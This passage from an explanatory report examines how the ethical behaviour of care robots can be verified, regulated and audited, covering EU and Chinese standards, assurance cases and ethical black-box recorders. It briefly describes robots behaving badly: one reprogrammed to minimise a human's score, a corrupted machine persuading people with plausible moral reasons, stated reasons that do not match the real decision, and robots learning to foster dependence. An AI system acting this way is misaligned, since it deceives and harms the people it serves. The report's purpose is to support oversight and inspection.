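The critics are right that the label "verified ethical robot" suggests much more than a proof about a few rules can support. But "safe robot" is not always an accurate replacement. If safety were all that mattered, the home robot could call for help after every fall. Its exception for people who refuse help protects their autonomy, possibly making them less safe. Leaving every decision to a human operator would not avoid the issue, because the robot would first have to share what it had seen in someone's home.

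### Risks that come with the reasoning

Cave and colleagues think there are good initial reasons to build machines that reason about ethics, but they warn that doing so creates risks of its own, partly because of scale. A minor fault in a widely sold robot affects everyone who uses it, which is far more people than a carer with poor judgement affects. If thousands of homes run one program, its developers may also spread their own values to people with different ones, perhaps without noticing. Cave and colleagues call this *value imperialism*.

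People may also lose practice in making moral decisions. Care staff who leave routine decisions about medication to a robot may never learn when to press a reluctant patient. Several ethical layers refer a decision to a person when the system's principles conflict or give no answer. Staff would then face mainly the hardest cases, possibly at short notice, with less experience than they would have had without the robot.

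Explanations can also mislead people, since a corrupted machine that gives convincing moral reasons might persuade them to accept harmful decisions. Cave and colleagues add the more speculative concern that machines with advanced reasoning might come to have moral claims of their own, which would limit how people could use them.

### What readable rules make possible

The defenders' best argument holds even if the rules are wrong at first. People ask each other for reasons for their moral decisions, challenge those reasons, and sometimes apologise or change their minds. Cave and colleagues argue that a machine fits into this practice better if it can give reasons for its decisions, provided those reasons reflect how it actually decided.

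A system's reasons matter most when its results are hard to judge. If a system recommends patients for one cancer treatment, people can evaluate it by counting deaths and unnecessary treatments. If a system sets priorities for a whole hospital, people who disagree about which patients should come first will also disagree about whether its results are good, so they need to see which values it put first. Similarly, Dennis and Fisher write in their 2018 survey that people may tolerate a satnav that picks a strange route without explanation, but are less likely to tolerate an unexplained violation of their privacy.

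With explicit rules, a complaint can lead to a specific correction. A daughter who thinks the robot waits too long after her father's refusal can point to the one-minute limit and ask for a shorter one. If a neural network had learned when to call, she could complain about the result, but there would be no rule to change. Explicit rules also let the smart home's developers trace its fault after they saw the result.

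Readability also reduces the danger shown in the shell-game experiment. The line that made the robot aggressive was easy to write, but an inspector could spot it just as easily, since it makes the robot minimise the human's score. Inspection helps only if the manufacturer has to show the code to someone outside the company and the robot in the home runs the version inspected.

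## What evidence do standards and laws ask for?

To sell a care robot in the European Union, a maker has to assess the robot's risks, document how the design reduces them and declare that it meets the legal health and safety requirements. For most machines, the maker may do all of this itself. Machinery law does not require anyone to prove that a robot's ethical rules are right, or that its program follows them.

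None of the standards described below certifies a robot as ethical either. The closest scheme is probably CertifAIEd, run by the engineering association IEEE. Its assessors judge AI products on accountability, privacy, transparency and bias. The CertifAIEd mark shows that a product met those criteria, but the criteria don't specify how long a care robot should respect a refusal of help.

### Standards for process, transparency and physical safety

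| Standard | Subject | Evidence it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | The design process | Records of how a team identified people's values and turned them into requirements |
| BS 8611:2023 | Ethical hazards of robots | An ethical risk assessment |
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency | A level for each group of people who need information |
| ISO 13482 | Safety of personal care robots | Risk assessment, measurements, practical tests, inspection of designs and software |
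| ISO 10218 | Safety of industrial robots | Similar evidence, including measured contact forces |

Under IEEE 7000, a team describes the planned use of a system, asks the people affected what benefits and harms they expect, ranks the values involved and derives requirements from them. SLEEC workshops could supply part of the record of this process. The standard specifies the process but not the result, so two companies could both follow it and build robots that respond in opposite ways when a person refuses help.

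The British standard BS 8611 starts from hazards instead of values. Its first edition, from 2016, listed 20 ethical hazards, such as deception and loss of privacy, with advice on reducing each risk and checking that the measures work. It is a guide, so it contains no strict requirements for a certifier to check.

IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, written information about the robot is enough to meet a low level. At a higher level, a user can ask the robot why it has just done something and get an answer. Explicit rules make such answers easier to produce, but an answer can be clear and accurate even when the rule is terrible. For example, a robot could correctly explain that it did not call for help because an unconscious person had not agreed to it.

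Evidence about physical safety is much more concrete. For industrial robots that work beside people, engineers measure the force and pressure of a collision and compare them with limits for each part of the body. Many of these limits come from the pain thresholds of 100 healthy adults, so they may not suit frail people.

Safety standards also grade the reliability of protective functions such as emergency stops. A common requirement in robotics is "performance level d", which means less than a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous failure per hour. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million hours without a failure, or over 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of components, the amount of duplication and the share of faults the system detects by itself. The calculation does not cover cases where the camera works but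 its software mistakes a person for an object.

Existing standards do not fit humanoids well. Cutting the power, which stops a wheeled robot, can make a walking one fall on somebody. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a guide prepared for a French trade magazine examined five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots, all unpublished when the guide was written. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with social and ethical questions.

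### European law in December 2026

The main EU law for robots is still the Machinery Directive of 2006. The Machinery Regulation will replace it on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). The AI Act, which covers AI in general, was originally going to impose its own requirements on "high-risk" AI in machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, instead requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

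| Date | What applies to robots |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first bans, including on some harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for listed high-risk uses, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

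The 2028 requirements will include risk management, data, technical documentation, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. A UK government memorandum in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, sets out two conditions a machine must meet for the requirements to apply. Its AI must either serve a safety purpose or endanger people if it fails, and the machine must belong to a category that requires an outside assessment. For some of these categories, the maker can avoid the outside assessment by following an official standard. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count, and the UK government expects few current machines to qualify.

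An ethical layer is harder to classify than a vision system that stops a robot from hitting people, which clearly has a safety purpose. The home robot's rule about calling for help after a fall protects the resident's health, so a regulator could treat the software that implements it as a safety component. But an assessor looking for health and safety risks might see the exception for people who refuse help only as a hazard.

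The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that makers must carry out risk assessments without waiting for the missing standards, using current technical standards and taking account of the state of science. A maker that follows an officially recognised standard under the AI Act will benefit from a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume its product meets the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise.

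The Machinery Regulation requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to be able to record data about their safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for a year so that authorities can check conformity. Where relevant, these machines must also communicate to their operators what they are going to do and why. These requirements would give investigators useful evidence, but only about safety.

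The AI Act may also cover some ethical functions through its rules on emotion recognition. A robot that inferred a resident's distress from facial expressions or heart rate would probably count as an emotion recognition system, so it would face the high-risk requirements from December 2027. Its maker would then have to document the system's accuracy. Someone would first have to decide what counts as distress, as with Assadi and Inverardi's distress score.

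### China's guidelines and its planned standard

On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, robots should carry markers identifying them as robots, and people should be able to suspend, adjust or end their operation.

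Legal Daily's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* reports that, under the guidelines, developers of robots for children, older people or people with disabilities should carry out a special risk assessment. If a robot offers long-term companionship, they should also assess how hard it would be for a user to give it up, and provide a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise the robot to increase attachment or the time people spend with it.

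On 2 December, China's industry ministry announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. The plan does not yet impose any duties. Legal Daily's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a public consultation from 3 to 9 December on the plan to write the standard. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it. The standard is one of nine mandatory standards planned for humanoids. An earlier draft framework, described in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), also called for standards on ethics and social impact.

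The items announced so far differ greatly in how far engineers could verify them:

| Proposed item | What a test or model checker could settle | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Constant identification as a robot | Whether the signal stays on | Whether a person with dementia understands it |
| One-click switch for emotional mode | Whether the mode turns off and stays off | Which behaviour counts as emotional |
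| Confirmation before intimate contact | Whether contact ever comes before confirmation | What counts as intimate, and whether a "yes" is real consent |
| Automatic protection in private settings | Whether the camera stops once the software detects such a setting | Which settings are private |
| Encryption and timely deletion of data | Whether the software encrypts and deletes the data as specified | How long is reasonable |
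| No "excessive" emotional companionship | Nothing until someone sets a limit | How much is excessive |
| No encouragement of emotional dependence | Whether the robot uses phrases from a banned list | Whether users become dependent |

Even the items that suit a model checker need careful wording. A natural formula for the rule about contact is

¬contact W confirmed

where W means that the left side holds until the right side becomes true, if it ever does. A robot that asked for permission once in January could touch the user whenever it liked for the rest of the year without violating this formula. The specification has to say which contact each confirmation covers, and when it expires.

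"Excessive" companionship would become testable if the standard limited emotional conversation to, say, two hours a day. But setting the limit would be an ethical judgement, and hours of conversation are a poor measure of dependence. One resident might talk to a robot for three hours a day and still see friends, while another might stop answering the telephone after a few short conversations a day. Researchers would need to follow users for months to find out whether they had become dependent.

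The research guidelines offer an alternative that an inspector could partly check by looking for a term in the robot's training objective that rewards longer use. This would catch only explicit rewards. If developers trained a robot on users' ratings and lonely users rated clinging behaviour highest, the robot could learn to encourage attachment even though nobody had set that as a goal.

### Assurance cases

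To combine these different kinds of evidence, engineers in aviation and other industries where failures can kill people often write an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. They start with a main claim, divide it into smaller claims and support each with evidence. They also state their assumptions, so that a reviewer can challenge a particular step. Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with separate symbols for claims, reasoning, context and evidence.

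*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes robot projects that use these arguments. Engineers combined a hazard analysis with laboratory experiments and simulation to argue that a drone for inspecting underground mines can return safely after losing its signal. They still need stronger evidence about harsh conditions underground. The developers of an underwater vehicle used the notation to break down its mission of following a pipe while avoiding obstacles. The workshop report nevertheless describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

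Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023) extended the method from safety to ethics in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*. The main claim in the pattern is that using a system in its intended setting is ethically acceptable. The supporting argument covers the benefits the system brings to each affected group, the risk of harm that remains and whether the system respects the group's autonomy. An argument about justice then covers whether the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed. Transparency supports all the other parts, because nobody can judge these claims without information about the system.

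Applied to the home robot, the argument might include these claims:

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The resident benefits | A trial comparing how soon help arrives with and without the robot |
| The remaining risk of injury is tolerable | Hazard analysis and safety tests |
| The rule about refusals suits this resident | Discussions with the resident, relatives and carers, with a record of objections |
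| The rules do not conflict | The output of a SLEEC checker |
| The program follows the rules | A model-checking result |
| The robot detects falls and understands refusals | Error rates measured in similar homes |
| No group bears an unfair share of the harm | Separate error rates for people with different accents or speech difficulties |

The model-checking result supports one of these seven claims. It also depends on smaller claims that need their own evidence, for example that the checked model matches the program on the robot and that nobody has changed the program since.

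The pattern applies to a particular use of a robot, not to the robot in general. The same robot and proof could support an acceptable case if the resident asked for the robot and a poor one if her family installed it against her wishes. Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a hypothetical robotaxi service, so their example shows how to build such an argument but not whether a regulator would accept it.

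Assurance cases can also give false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that it missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. Developers who believe that their robot is ethical could make the same mistake, so someone independent should try to refute their assurance case before anyone relies on it.

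### The ethical black box

An assurance case sets out before an accident why people expected a robot to behave well, but afterwards investigators need to know what it did. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to continuously store the robot's sensor data and relevant internal states. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neighbour who finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders around apparently aimlessly.

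For the home robot, a good record could separate failures that look identical to the neighbour:

| What the record shows | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| The camera captured the fall, but the robot never formed the belief that someone had fallen | Perception |
| The robot believed that someone had fallen, but did nothing | The decision program |
| The program issued a call, but no connection followed | The telephone or network |
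| The smoke alarm required a call while a refusal prohibited it | Conflicting rules |
| The person refused help, and the robot waited as its rule required | Possibly the rule itself |

The recorder has to store raw sensor data as well as the robot's beliefs. If it stored only "nobody has fallen", investigators could not tell whether the camera had missed the woman or the software had misread the picture. It should also be independent of the controller, because a fault could otherwise disable the robot and erase the evidence. Safe-ROS needs separate hardware for the same reason.

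A large AI model that plans the robot's actions can write a reason for each one, but investigators could not assume that the stated reason reflects how the model chose the action. They would have to rely more on the recorded inputs and outputs, and on rerunning the same model under similar conditions.

Such a recorder may also store months of private life. The planned Chinese ethics standard would require makers to delete data within set limits and give each robot a tamper-proof identifier for tracing incidents. A separate planned standard would cover data recording. Investigators could use the identifier to find the responsible company, but not to learn why the robot failed to call. If the recorder deletes its data after a day, a family that discovers a problem a week later will have no record to examine. Keeping everything for a year would help the family, but the resident would lose much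 more privacy if someone stole the data.
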